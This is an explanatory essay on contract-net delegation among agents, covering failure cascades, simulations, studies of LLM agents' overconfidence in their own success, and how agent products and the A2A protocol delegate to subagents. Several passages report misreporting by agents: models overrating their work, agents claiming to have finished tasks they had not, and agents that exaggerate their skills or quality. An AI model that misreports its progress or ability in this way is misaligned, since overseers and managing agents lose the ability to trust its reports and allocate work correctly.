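In a cascade, one node's failure leads to another's. Suppose three nodes stop on the same afternoon. If each had a worn-out disk, the failures are independent. If a power cut stopped all three, the failures share a cause, but none caused another. It is a cascade if the first node's disk failed, the second took over its work and became overloaded, and the third then stopped because it needed the second's results. Giving the work to another node is a good response to a worn-out disk, but it can contribute to a cascade by overloading that node.

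### Replacing a failed contractor

In Smith's protocol, when a contractor fails, its manager announces the task again. His specification also allows routine status checks, like the "Hello" and "I heard you" messages that the ARPANET's switching computers exchanged.

He says less about what happens when a manager fails. Nodes keep completed contracts for that case, but he doesn't describe how they would use them. Suppose A's contractor B fails after its subcontractor C has finished half of a map. A awards B's task to E, which announces the same half again. C could bid and supply its stored result. But A has no record of C to pass on to E, so E may award the work to a node that starts from the beginning.

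Announcing a task again works only under certain conditions:

- The manager can see that the contractor has failed. A wrong answer that looks right doesn't trigger a new announcement.
- The manager is still running and still has the task's specification.
- Another node can do the task and has time for it.
- The fault lies with the contractor. If the task itself is impossible, the next contractor will fail too.
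- Doing the task twice causes no harm. A contractor that was only slow may still finish. A second map is merely a waste, but a second payment to a supplier is a loss.

### The odds for a tree of 13 agents

If a root node has three contractors, and each of those has three contractors of its own, the tree contains 13 agents. If the job needs all of them, each succeeds 95 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, the chance that all 13 succeed is 0.95^13, or about 51 percent.

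Now allow one retry for each failure that somebody detects. If *d* is the share of failures detected, each task succeeds with probability

0.95 + 0.05 × *d* × 0.95

| Failures detected and retried once | One task succeeds | All 13 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 51% |
| Half | 97.4% | 71% |
| Nine in ten | 99.3% | 91% |
| All | 99.75% | 97% |

If managers detect only half the failures, the success rate stays at about 71 percent even with unlimited retries, because nobody retries a task that seems to have succeeded. Better detection therefore helps much more than extra attempts. The 97 percent figure assumes that the principal can replace the root, which has no manager within the tree. Otherwise, the figure is 92 percent.

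These numbers assume that agents fail independently, and shared causes would change them. Suppose all 13 nodes run the same faulty program, which makes them all fail together in 5 percent of jobs. The whole job then succeeds 95 percent of the time without retries, compared with 51 percent when failures are independent. But a retry would not help, because the replacement runs the same program. In a cascade, the first failure makes others more likely, so the 95 percent figure for each agent no longer holds after that failure.

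### How one death restarts a chain

Managers commonly use timeouts to detect failure. If a contractor hasn't reported by the time it promised, its manager announces the task again. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Domain-Independent Fault Handling Services in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Dellarocas and Klein (2000) point out that one contractor's death can then cause timeouts at every level above it, which they call "unzippering".

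Suppose A awards a task to B, B subcontracts part of it to C, and C subcontracts part of that to D. Each contractor needs ten minutes for its own work and can't start until it has its subcontractor's result. D therefore promises a result after 10 minutes, C after 20 and B after 30. D dies after two minutes. If awards take no time and managers ignore late results, this follows:

| Minute | Event |
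|---|---|
| 2 | D dies |
| 10 | C has no result from D and hires a replacement |
| 20 | B has no result from C and replaces C, whose successor has to hire a subcontractor of its own |
| 30 | A has no result from B and replaces B, whose successor starts the whole chain again |
| 60 | A receives the result |

The job takes twice as long as planned, and the agents make nine contracts where four would have been enough. B and A replaced contractors that were working normally. If they had waited, A would have had its result at minute 40. If C had learned immediately that D had failed, A would have had the result at minute 32.

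Longer deadlines would prevent the unnecessary replacements, but they would have to more than double at each level up the chain. C must promise its result within 30 minutes instead of 20 to leave time for one retry of D's task, and B must then promise its result within 70 minutes instead of 30 to leave time for one retry of C's. If B fails early, A may wait more than an hour before it notices.

The death of an agent in the middle of the chain also affects the agents below it. If C dies, D keeps working for a manager that no longer exists. Dellarocas and Klein call tasks like D's orphaned. Orphaned tasks tie up contractors that other managers may need.

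### Experiments with dying agents

Dellarocas and Klein tested timeouts in a simulated contract net. Three top-level managers repeatedly announced jobs, and each full job required a tree of 15 agents on four levels. A contractor could do any task in the tree but hold only one at a time. Contractors died at random, with about one death per 100 short tasks or per ten long ones. A new agent with the same skills replaced each dead one.

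Contractors near the top of a tree stay occupied while they wait for those below, so the difference between short and long tasks is larger than it looks. A full tree occupies its 14 contractors for a total of at least 22 task lengths. This leads to about two contractor failures per tree with long tasks, but only about one in every five trees with short tasks.

Dellarocas and Klein compared agents that relied on timeouts with agents that used a monitoring service. The service regularly polled working contractors to check that they were still running. When one failed, the service notified its manager to announce the task again immediately and removed the failed agent from the directory that managers used to find contractors. It also created a stand-in to manage any orphaned subtasks. If a replacement manager announced the same subtask, the stand-in could bid with the work already under way,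 and its early completion time made the bid hard to beat.

With long tasks and deep trees, timeouts raised the average completion time to between six and seven times the failure-free time, while the service kept it to between 1.6 and 2.2 times. With short tasks and 50 contractors, enough for three full trees, the service kept the average within 1 percent of the failure-free time.

Timeouts did slightly better in one case, when tasks were short, only 16 contractors were available and there was a single level of contracting. The service checked on contractors about twice per short task, so it didn't find deaths much sooner than a timeout would. But early detection led more managers to announce tasks again while contractors were scarce, which increased competition for them. In deeper trees, the benefit of saving orphaned work roughly cancelled this out.

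The longest completion time was lower with the service in all four combinations of task length and number of contractors, but Dellarocas and Klein ran only one simulation per condition. Their timeout agents also didn't check whether a contractor was alive before replacing it. In the example above, a single status check by B would have shown that C was still working. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for checking on contractors than for having a separate service do the checking. Such a service needs to know who is working for whom across the whole network, and Dellarocas and Klein left the service's own failures for later work.

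Agents that can hold only one task may also block one another. If three full trees grow at the same pace, their upper two levels of contractors need 18 agents. With only 16 available, none is left for the bottom level, and no agent can finish. Dellarocas and Klein don't report this kind of deadlock. Smith's nodes avoid it because they can take on other work while they wait for a subcontractor.

An agent can disrupt many jobs without crashing. Dellarocas and Klein describe a fraudulent agent that claims to have every skill, promises to finish any task almost instantly and then returns nothing. A manager that chooses the fastest bidder will give it the task, time out, announce the task again and possibly choose the same agent again. Retrying helps only if the system records which agents complete their tasks.

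### When messages arrive too fast

Overload can also begin without any failure. In TRACONET, the freight system, every open bid lengthened the capacity check an agent made before its next bid, so busy agents fell further behind.

Suppose an agent takes one second to check an announcement, plus a tenth of a second for each bid it has open, and an announcement arrives every two seconds. An agent with five open bids takes 1.5 seconds per check and keeps up. With 15, each check takes 2.5 seconds, so the backlog grows by one announcement every ten seconds.

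The delay could spread to other agents. In each pass through its main loop, a TRACONET agent handled announcements before it looked at the bids it had received, so an agent with a long backlog of announcements would be slow to tell bidders that they had lost. The losing bids would stay open longer, which would slow the bidders' own checks.

Sandholm's remedy of ignoring old announcements limits the backlog. In the example, an agent that skips announcements older than 20 seconds never has more than about ten waiting, though it may miss a delivery it could have made at the lowest cost.

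In Smith's protocol, announcing tasks again after they receive no bids adds traffic just when every node is busy. If 50 waiting tasks are announced again every ten seconds, each node has to examine five announcements a second. Node available messages avoid this load.

These remedies work best when agents cooperate. A self-interested agent gains from every extra offer that might lead to a contract, while other agents have to spend time reading it. Sandholm and Lesser therefore suggest charging for messages. If sending an offer costs 1 and a contract would bring in 20, an offer with a one in ten chance of success is still worth sending, but one with a one in fifty chance isn't. Agents could also track and punish those that send too many offers. Or an agent could charge a processing fee to anyone who accepts its offer, which discourages replies from agents with little interest in the contract.

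Long, unimportant tasks can also occupy the contractors before urgent ones arrive, a problem Dellarocas and Klein call "resource poaching". Better bidding doesn't help if the contractors are already busy. Dellarocas and Klein propose comparing the priority of waiting tasks with that of tasks under way, and interrupting the less important work. Smith's nodes couldn't interrupt work in this way.

### Crowding caused by old information

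Agents can overload one another by reacting to the same information. Suppose many agents use two equally good resources, R1 and R2, and each agent picks the one that seems less busy, which at first is R1. Information about the queues arrives late, so the agents keep choosing R1 after it has become the busier of the two. When they learn of this, they switch to R2 and overload it instead. Models from the late 1980s produced such oscillations, and sometimes chaotic behaviour, in agents that shared two resources and acted on outdated information.

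Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2008), in *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation*, simulated 20 agents that chose between two queues. A message took 20 units of time to travel and a task took 20 to perform. After each result, an agent paused for about 40 units before its next request. They also tested a remedy in which a resource rejects requests at random, more often when it is busy, and the rejected agent tries the other resource. The table gives the average completion time and its standard deviation over 100 runs:

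| Age of the information | Without rejections | With random rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 160 ± 4 | 160 ± 6 |
| 50 units | 160 ± 7 | 160 ± 6 |
| 100 units | 167 ± 8 | 161 ± 6 |

The average rose only a little because an uneven split wastes no capacity until one queue is empty. Two busy resources together finish a task every ten units, so each of the 20 agents gets a turn every 200 units. Subtracting the pause of 40 leaves 160 for the request. The average goes above 160 only when one resource runs out of work.

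Crowding did more harm when it also lowered the quality of the result. In a second simulation, each resource had 15 places, worth 15, 14 and so on down to 1. If all 20 agents hold places and are split evenly between the two resources, the average place they hold is worth 10.5. If 15 choose one resource and five the other, the average is 9.25. In the simulation, average quality fell from 9.6 with current information to 7.6 with information 100 time units old. Random rejections brought it back to 9.6, but the resources turned down about two-thirds of requests, and the agents completed about 9 percent fewer tasks.

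To reduce rejections, Klein and colleagues had resources reject requests only when their load swung regularly. When one resource fills up as the other empties, agents are switching between them, whereas if both become busy together, overall demand has probably risen. With current information, this change cut rejections in the second simulation from 59 percent to 6 percent.

Another approach is to change how the agents are designed. Klein and colleagues describe a method by Tad Hogg in which agents use records of past loads, and those that look back by a suitable amount do best and multiply. An agent that looks back exactly one full swing sees a load close to the current one. Klein and colleagues object that in an open network nobody controls how other people's agents choose.

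They didn't study contract nets. Ordinary bidding should reduce the problem there, because managers receive fresh bids from idle nodes. The risk is greater when managers rely on stored information. Managers in CNET prefer the most recent volunteer, so ten managers with the same list could all send their tasks to one node, where the tasks would queue while other volunteers stayed idle.

### When distribution limits the damage

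Smith expected a contract net's performance to decline gradually as nodes fail, because no single node's failure can block the whole negotiation. A contract tree still depends on its root, but other jobs in the network can continue if the root fails.

How well the network absorbs a failure depends on its spare capacity. Suppose *n* equally capable nodes are each busy for a share *u* of the time. If one fails and the others divide its work equally, the load on each becomes

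*u* × *n* / (*n* − 1)

If one of four nodes fails when each is 80 percent busy, the other three would have to work at 107 percent of capacity, and their queues would keep growing. With 20 such nodes, the load on the rest would rise only to 84 percent. The effect depends on how many nodes can do the particular task, so a network of 20 nodes in which only four have the right sensor is no safer for sensor work than a network of just those four.

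Distribution therefore limits the damage when failures are visible and independent, and when enough suitable nodes have time to spare. Near full capacity, delays cause timeouts, and timeouts create duplicate tasks that cause more delays. Among self-interested agents, a manager may replace a missing contractor by hiring one away from another manager, which leaves another chain short of a contractor. In an overloaded network, a manager may do better to check that its contractor is still running and keep waiting than to announce the task again.

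## Whether LLM agents can judge their own ability to do a task

A dispatch centre in TRACONET could calculate the cost of a delivery by trying to fit it into its route plan. An LLM agent asked to fix a software bug has no comparable plan to work from. It can read the task and state its chance of success, but there is usually no calculation behind that number for a manager to check.

This estimate can affect a bid more than the cost of the work does. Suppose an agent receives its bid only if it succeeds, and pays a penalty if it fails. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, use this formula for the lowest bid at which the agent breaks even, where *p* is its estimated chance of success:

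break-even bid = (cost + penalty × (1 − *p*)) / *p*

If the work costs 10 cents and failing carries a $2 penalty, an agent that estimates its chance of success at 0.6 has to bid $1.50 to break even, while one that estimates 0.9 can bid about 33 cents. At an estimate of 0.8, doubling the cost of the work raises the break-even bid by only 12.5 cents.

### Two ways an estimate can be wrong

Overconfidence is an agent's average estimate of its chance of success minus its actual success rate. Discrimination is how well its estimates separate the tasks it completes from the tasks it fails. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

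Suppose three agents each try the same four tasks, and each completes the first two and fails the others:

| | Agent X | Agent Y | Agent Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 (success) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Task 2 (success) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Task 3 (failure) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Task 4 (failure) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Average estimate | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Overconfidence | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

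X is overconfident, but a manager with this information could subtract 0.25 from X's estimates and still use them to choose which tasks to give it. Y isn't overconfident, but its estimates don't help a manager choose among these tasks. Z ranks three of the four pairs correctly and puts tasks 2 and 3 in the wrong order. A manager can use past results to correct an agent's average estimate, but no fixed correction can improve the agent's discrimination.

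### Predictions on coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested Meta's Llama models (versions 3 to 4), OpenAI's GPT models (GPT-4o to GPT-5.1) and Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.5 to Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5). OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

In the first experiment, the models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and attempted the tasks separately. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning, since a model could otherwise have solved a task before making its prediction. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed to make this distinction better, although most of them had a lower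 AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

The second experiment offered each model 512 sequences of nine contracts. The model could accept or decline each contract, earning $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for an incorrect one. It could solve half the tasks, so it would earn zero on average by accepting every contract or none, and $4.50 per sequence by accepting only those it could solve. After each contract it accepted, the model was told whether it had succeeded, and it could see all its earlier contracts.

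The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts, and their profits rose substantially. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of them, the right proportion. It had not become better at recognizing which tasks it could do, so it earned more by taking fewer risks. This works for any agent that recognizes such tasks better than chance. If an agent can do five tasks out of ten and declines the five it is least sure of, it might succeed at four of the rest and earn $3 instead of nothing. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. After nine contracts, every model's average estimate was still above 50 percent.

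Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates. To maximize average profit, an agent should accept any of these contracts when it estimates its chance of success at more than 50 percent. The models used higher thresholds, but each mostly applied its own consistently. They did poorly because their estimates were too high. If a model estimates an 80 percent chance of success, its expected profit is 60 cents per contract, but it makes nothing on average if it succeeds only half the time.

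The evidence for rationality is somewhat weaker than it appears. Barkan and colleagues also estimated how much each model seemed to value money, and found that every model preferred more profit to less. Their method gives this result for any thresholds between 0 and 100 percent, so it isn't a separate test of rationality. A model that accepts almost every contract will also appear to have a consistent threshold, so the finding is most convincing for the models that turned down many.

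The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a reported problem in real software. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls per task, such as running a command, and gave a new estimate after each one. The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the work went on, but only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their discrimination improved at first, because they quickly became confident about the tasks they would complete, but then fell below its starting level as they slowly became confident about the ones they would fail. Most of the OpenAI models got better at telling the two kinds of task apart. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

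### Asking an agent to look for bugs

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which required changes to about four files on average. One copy of a model did the work, and a separate copy, which could read the files but not run tests, estimated the chance of success. In one version of the experiment, the second copy had to look for bugs in the finished work before giving its estimate.

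| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overconfidence before the work | 35 points | 77 points | 37 points |
| Overconfidence after the work | 39 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Overconfidence after looking for bugs | 26 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
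| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Before starting work, Google's Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99 percent on average, so its estimates could barely distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. After reviewing the finished work, it predicted 77 percent success, but the actual rate was 22 percent.

All three models were slightly better at distinguishing their successes from their failures before attempting the tasks than in the ordinary review afterwards, perhaps because a plausible-looking solution raised their confidence. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance.

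Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. An ordinary reviewer gave one single-line fix, which later failed, an 85 percent chance of working. The reviewer that looked for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the missing information, and estimated 25 percent. With GPT, however, estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad solutions, so lowering every estimate by a fixed amount would have had a similar effect. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad solutions, though this could be chance. Looking for bugs also raised the cost per task from 23 cents to 52.

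A manager can't rely on agreement between models either. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of these shared predictions were right.

Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates of the chance of success fell as the work progressed in 97 percent of Claude's runs, whereas Barkan and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models grew more confident. One possible reason is that Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy that was watching. Both found that Claude models were worse at telling success from failure late in a run than early, so a manager has reason to doubt a Claude contractor's own progress reports.

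### Easier tasks and newer models

Fradkin and Krishnan found a different pattern on 93 easier software tasks, from a set called SWE-bench Lite:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.9% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% |

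Only Gemini was overconfident here. For four of the six models, all except the two Claude models, the estimates were less accurate than giving every task the model's overall success rate.

Claude Opus 4.5 was in both studies. Before starting the harder tasks, it estimated its chance of success at about 64 percent, and it completed 27 percent of them. For the easier tasks, it estimated about 77 percent and completed 81 percent. Its success rate was 54 points lower on the harder tasks, but its estimate was only about 13 points lower. The studies used different prompts and tools, so the comparison is rough. But if estimates change this little with difficulty, a correction that works for easy tasks will be wrong for hard ones.

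In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had newer models rebuild existing programs from scratch and then score their own work out of 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs whose actual scores were below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. The study was preliminary and didn't include Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, the newest models in the paper's main experiments.

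The models were also poor at predicting how many tokens or how much time a task would take. In Fradkin and Krishnan's study, GPT-5.2 predicted it would use about 2,900 tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) per task, but used about 25,000. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that GPT-5.5 overestimated its time, predicting an average of 72 minutes but finishing in 17.5.

Some models are better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones when the questions are short. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) reports an AUROC on the multiple-choice test MMLU of 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.79 for Opus 4.7, but only 0.65 for GPT-5.4. Confidence in a short answer may be a poor predictor of whether an agent can complete a job with dozens of steps.

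### Choosing the highest estimate

Competition among bidders makes errors in their estimates more harmful. Suppose five agents each succeed half the time, and their estimates are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9. The average estimate is 0.7, which is already 0.2 too high. If the manager chooses the agent with the highest estimate, the winning estimate averages

0.5 + 0.4 × 5/6 ≈ 0.83

The winner still succeeds only half the time. The gap grows with the number of bidders:

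| Bidders | Average winning estimate | Actual chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The manager tends to choose the agent that most overestimates its own ability, which economists call the winner's curse. This can happen even when the agents are honest and their estimates are right on average. If the five estimates were spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, the winning one would average 0.63.

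Choosing the agent with the highest estimate still works if agents differ more in ability than in how much they misjudge it. In Fradkin and Krishnan's study, the models' success rates differed by about 5 points but their average estimates differed by more than 31, so choosing the highest estimate mostly selected the most optimistic model.

They used the estimates to simulate auctions in which each model bid alone against a random price limit between $0 and $1, with a $2 penalty for failure. Gemini won 85 percent of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5 percent, although both solved 80.6 percent of the tasks. Gemini earned 30 cents per task, somewhat less than the 35 cents its estimates implied. GPT-5.2 earned less than a cent per task, but would have earned 39 cents with perfect knowledge of its abilities. Excessive caution therefore reduced earnings more than overconfidence did on these fairly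 easy tasks.

The six models also bid against each other for 50 of the tasks and carried out the ones they won. In one run, Gemini won many tasks with aggressive bids and then did them badly, and the group solved 23, compared with 27 when another model assigned the tasks directly. But the group solved 29 in an earlier run of the same market, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Self-reported and attested quality

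A manager can also choose contractors by a general quality score instead of an estimate for each task. Contractors may report this score themselves, or a third party may attest it (check it and vouch for it). *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) compared self-reported and attested scores, mainly in simulation.

The simulated pool had ten agents with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly, and three exaggerated it by 0.35 to 0.45. The quality of each result was the agent's true quality plus a small random error. Over 100 tasks, choosing agents at random gave an average quality of 0.68. Choosing the highest self-reported score gave 0.55, because the manager always picked one of the exaggerators. Choosing by attested quality gave 0.95.

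The last figure is the best result attestation could achieve, because the attested scores were the agents' true quality. A real test would measure quality with some error, and its results would go out of date when a developer changed the agent.

Prakash then varied the share of dishonest agents, the amount of exaggeration and the size of the pool. Choosing agents by their self-reported scores did worse than choosing at random in 10 of the 36 combinations, mostly when at least 30 percent of the agents exaggerated by a medium or large amount.

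A small test with real models used Claude Sonnet, the smaller Claude Haiku, and a copy of Haiku that had instructions to answer in one or two sentences. Prakash assigned the limited copy the highest claimed quality. On ten reasoning tasks, with Sonnet grading the answers from 1 to 10, the results were:

| How the manager chose | Average grade |
|---|---|
| At random | 9.30 |
| By claimed quality | 8.90 |
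| By attested quality | 9.30 |

This test gives little support to the simulation. The difference is small, there were only ten tasks, Sonnet graded its own answers, and choosing by attested scores did no better than choosing at random. The models did not exaggerate on their own, so the test shows only what can happen when a manager accepts a false claim.

### What each remedy needs

A manager has several ways to reduce its dependence on an agent's own estimate:

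| Remedy | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | Past results of the same agent on similar tasks | Little help with new agents or unfamiliar tasks |
| Trial tasks | Tasks with known answers, and the money to run them | A few trials can rank agents wrongly |
| Outside checks | A reliable way to judge the result | They usually come after the manager has spent time and money |
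| Penalties for failed bids | Proof of failure, and a way to collect | They deter agents that expect to fail, which may not be the ones that do |
| Scoring rules | Known outcomes, and an agent that responds to its score | They can't reveal what the agent doesn't know |

Track records are good at correcting a model's average estimate of its own success. Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a short summary of its past success rate, its past estimates and its results on similar software. The average estimate rose from 72.7 to 80.6 percent, close to the actual success rate of 79.0 percent. But the estimates were slightly less accurate than giving every task the same number, and average profit in the simulated auction didn't improve.

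A manager can also use past results to judge the task without asking the agent. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that a predictor using only fixed properties of a task, before any work began, reached an AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified. A manager can use such a predictor to identify risky tasks, but not to distinguish good attempts at a task from bad ones.

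Trial tasks help when an agent has no record, but the manager may need many of them. If one agent succeeds 80 percent of the time and another 60 percent, and each does ten trial tasks, the weaker agent will do at least as well about 22 percent of the time. If a contractor subcontracts, the agent that passed the trial also may not be the one that does the job.

Outside checks work well when a manager can run a test, as it can with much software. Asking another language model is less reliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines agents that claimed to have finished a task when they hadn't. Across five LLM judges and five ways of prompting them, the best AUROC on one benchmark was 0.65. Simple detectors that looked for telltale words reached 0.83, but they had to be trained on examples of past successes and failures.

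Predicting failure while a task is under way is harder still. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did no better than chance at predicting from partial records which agent runs would fail. A simple statistical model reached an AUROC of 0.62. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that early signs of uncertainty did not reliably predict failure in long tasks.

Penalties depend on what an agent believes about itself. If a job pays $1 for success and costs $3 for failure, an agent should accept it when it thinks its chance is above 75 percent. Two agents with wrong estimates would both make the wrong choice:

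| | Estimate | Actual chance | Decision | Average result if it took the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident agent | 83% | 50% | Accepts | Loses $1.00 |
| Underconfident agent | 63% | 80% | Declines | Gains $0.20 |

Penalties are more useful over repeated contracts, if the agent learns from its losses or its owner adjusts its bids. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, only some models learned to decline more work.

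Scoring rules reward accurate probabilities directly. Under the Brier rule, an agent that reports probability *c* receives

score = 1 − (*c* − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the agent believes its chance is 0.6, it expects a score of 0.76 for reporting 0.6, but only 0.67 for reporting 0.9. The honest report always has the highest expected score. In an auction, however, an agent might accept a lower score if exaggerating won it a profitable job. The manager also sees only the winner's result, so it can't score the losers' estimates for the same task.

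An agent in training doesn't face this conflict because it isn't competing for work. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step how likely it was to complete the whole task. After each attempt, the training rewarded the model according to how well these probabilities matched the result.

In ALFWorld, a set of text-based simulated household tasks, four versions of this training raised the AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The model completed about as many tasks as before. The average gap between its probabilities and the actual results also fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but Hathidara notes that much of this drop came from the model learning that it usually failed.

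The training mainly helped the model recognize which tasks it would fail, and did not clearly improve its ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Recognizing those tasks is the more useful skill for bidding, since an agent has to bid before it starts work. But the model made its first estimate after choosing its first action, and the main results come from a small model in a text game. Training a frontier model to bid accurately on software or business tasks could be harder, and would require many tasks with checkable results.

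## How LLM agent systems assign tasks, and which contract net assumptions they meet

A manager that has to choose among contractors can use their estimates of their own ability. In some of the most widely used LLM agent products, the manager does not choose among contractors, because it creates one for the task.

### Orchestrators that start their own contractors

Claude Code, a programming agent, can start a subagent, which is a separate LLM agent with its own context window (the text a model can process at one time). According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each type of subagent has a short description, and Claude uses these descriptions to decide when to delegate. Claude then writes the instructions for the task, and the subagent does the work and returns only a summary.

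In Smith's terms, this is a directed award, except that the contractor has no formal right to refuse. A subagent normally starts without the conversation history, so it can't notice if Claude leaves out part of the user's request.

OpenAI describes a similar arrangement for its agents Codex and ChatGPT Work. At most settings, they delegate only if the user or a project's instructions call for it. At the highest setting, Ultra, ChatGPT can start subagents without being asked when parallel work would help. Codex waits for all the results it requested and combines them. In one of OpenAI's examples for programmers, an agent has to summarize two software releases, and the instructions assign one subagent to each.

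In Smith's contract net, managers delegated tasks to use another node's processor, sensors or expertise. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives a different reason to delegate: logs and exploration notes can make a long conversation less reliable. A copy of the same model can help with this even though it has no skill the manager lacks. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends subagents for jobs that involve ten or more files or at least three independent pieces of work, and for checking finished code without the assumptions of the agent that wrote it.

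The contract net requirement that tasks be fairly independent still applies. OpenAI advises users to start with tasks that mostly involve reading, because agents that edit code at the same time can create conflicts.

### Limits on further delegation

Products differ in whether a subagent can start agents of its own:

| Product | Further delegation | Limit on numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Allowed down to a maximum depth, if the subagent has the tool for it | Not comparable |
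| Codex | An example configuration from June 2026 sets a maximum depth of 1 | A cap on subagents open at once, set to 6 in the same example |
| OpenClaw | Allowed down to a depth that the user sets | Five active children per agent by default |

The rules on nested subagents have changed quickly. claudefa.st, a third-party site, reports that version 2.1.172 of Claude Code turned on nested subagents while the official documentation still ruled them out. The same release fixed a bug that left a subagent marked as active after a nested agent it had started was stopped. The settings OpenAI listed for Codex in September 2026 include a cap on simultaneous subagents but no longer include a maximum nesting depth.

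In OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, an agent at the maximum depth doesn't receive the tools for starting others, which prevents an endless chain of re-delegation. OpenClaw also limits each agent to five active child agents, but it sets no shared limit across agents, so three levels below the root could together contain 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 active agents.

### The Agent2Agent protocol

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to give agents from different developers a shared way to find one another and exchange tasks. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) describes how the protocol worked in its first months.

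An agent publishes an Agent Card, a structured file that lists its skills, its network address and how other agents can prove their identity to it. A client agent, the manager in Smith's terms, reads the card and sends a task with a unique identifier. The task is first *submitted* and then *working*. If the contractor needs more input, it changes the state to *input-required*, and the client replies using the same identifier. The task ends as *completed*, *failed* or *canceled*.

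| Contract net function | Agent2Agent in mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| Advertise abilities | Agent Card |
| Compare bids | No mechanism for economic negotiation |
| Award a task | The client sends it to the agent it has chosen |
| Report progress and results | Status updates and a final result, called an artifact |
| Pay the contractor | Outside the basic protocol |

An Agent Card resembles Smith's node available message, but it is a standing advertisement and doesn't show that the agent is free. Two agents could still negotiate through ordinary messages, with one requesting a price and the other sending a quote. They would also have to agree on how long the quote was binding and what either would owe for withdrawing.

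An agent can be a contractor to one agent and a client to another, so delegating a task again fits the protocol's structure. The original client wouldn't learn about the second task from the status of the first alone. Any rule on whether the contractor may subcontract, or who is liable if it does, would also have to come from a separate agreement.

### COALESCE: outsourcing by comparing costs

Bhatt and colleagues designed COALESCE to decide when an LLM agent should send a task to another agent, possibly over A2A. The client divides its job and, for each part, estimates what the work would cost in computing, memory, energy, wear on its hardware and other tasks it would have to postpone. It compares this with the contractor's price plus the costs of transferring data, checking and integrating the result, delay and risk. The risk cost is

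task value × [1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)]

where *f*, *s* and *q* are the chances of failure, a security breach and poor quality. Suppose a task is worth $10 and these chances are 10, 1 and 10 percent. The risk cost is then $1.98. If the contractor charges $1 and the other costs come to 50 cents, outsourcing costs $3.48, so a client that can do the task for $3 should keep it.

In COALESCE, the client removes contractors whose skills are a poor match and ranks the rest by cost, reliability, speed and security. It outsources only if the best one scores highly enough. In one out of ten decisions, it instead picks a contractor at random, which lets it learn about agents it would otherwise never try. The client makes the whole comparison itself, and contractors don't bid. TRACONET also compared agents' costs, but each centre calculated its own.

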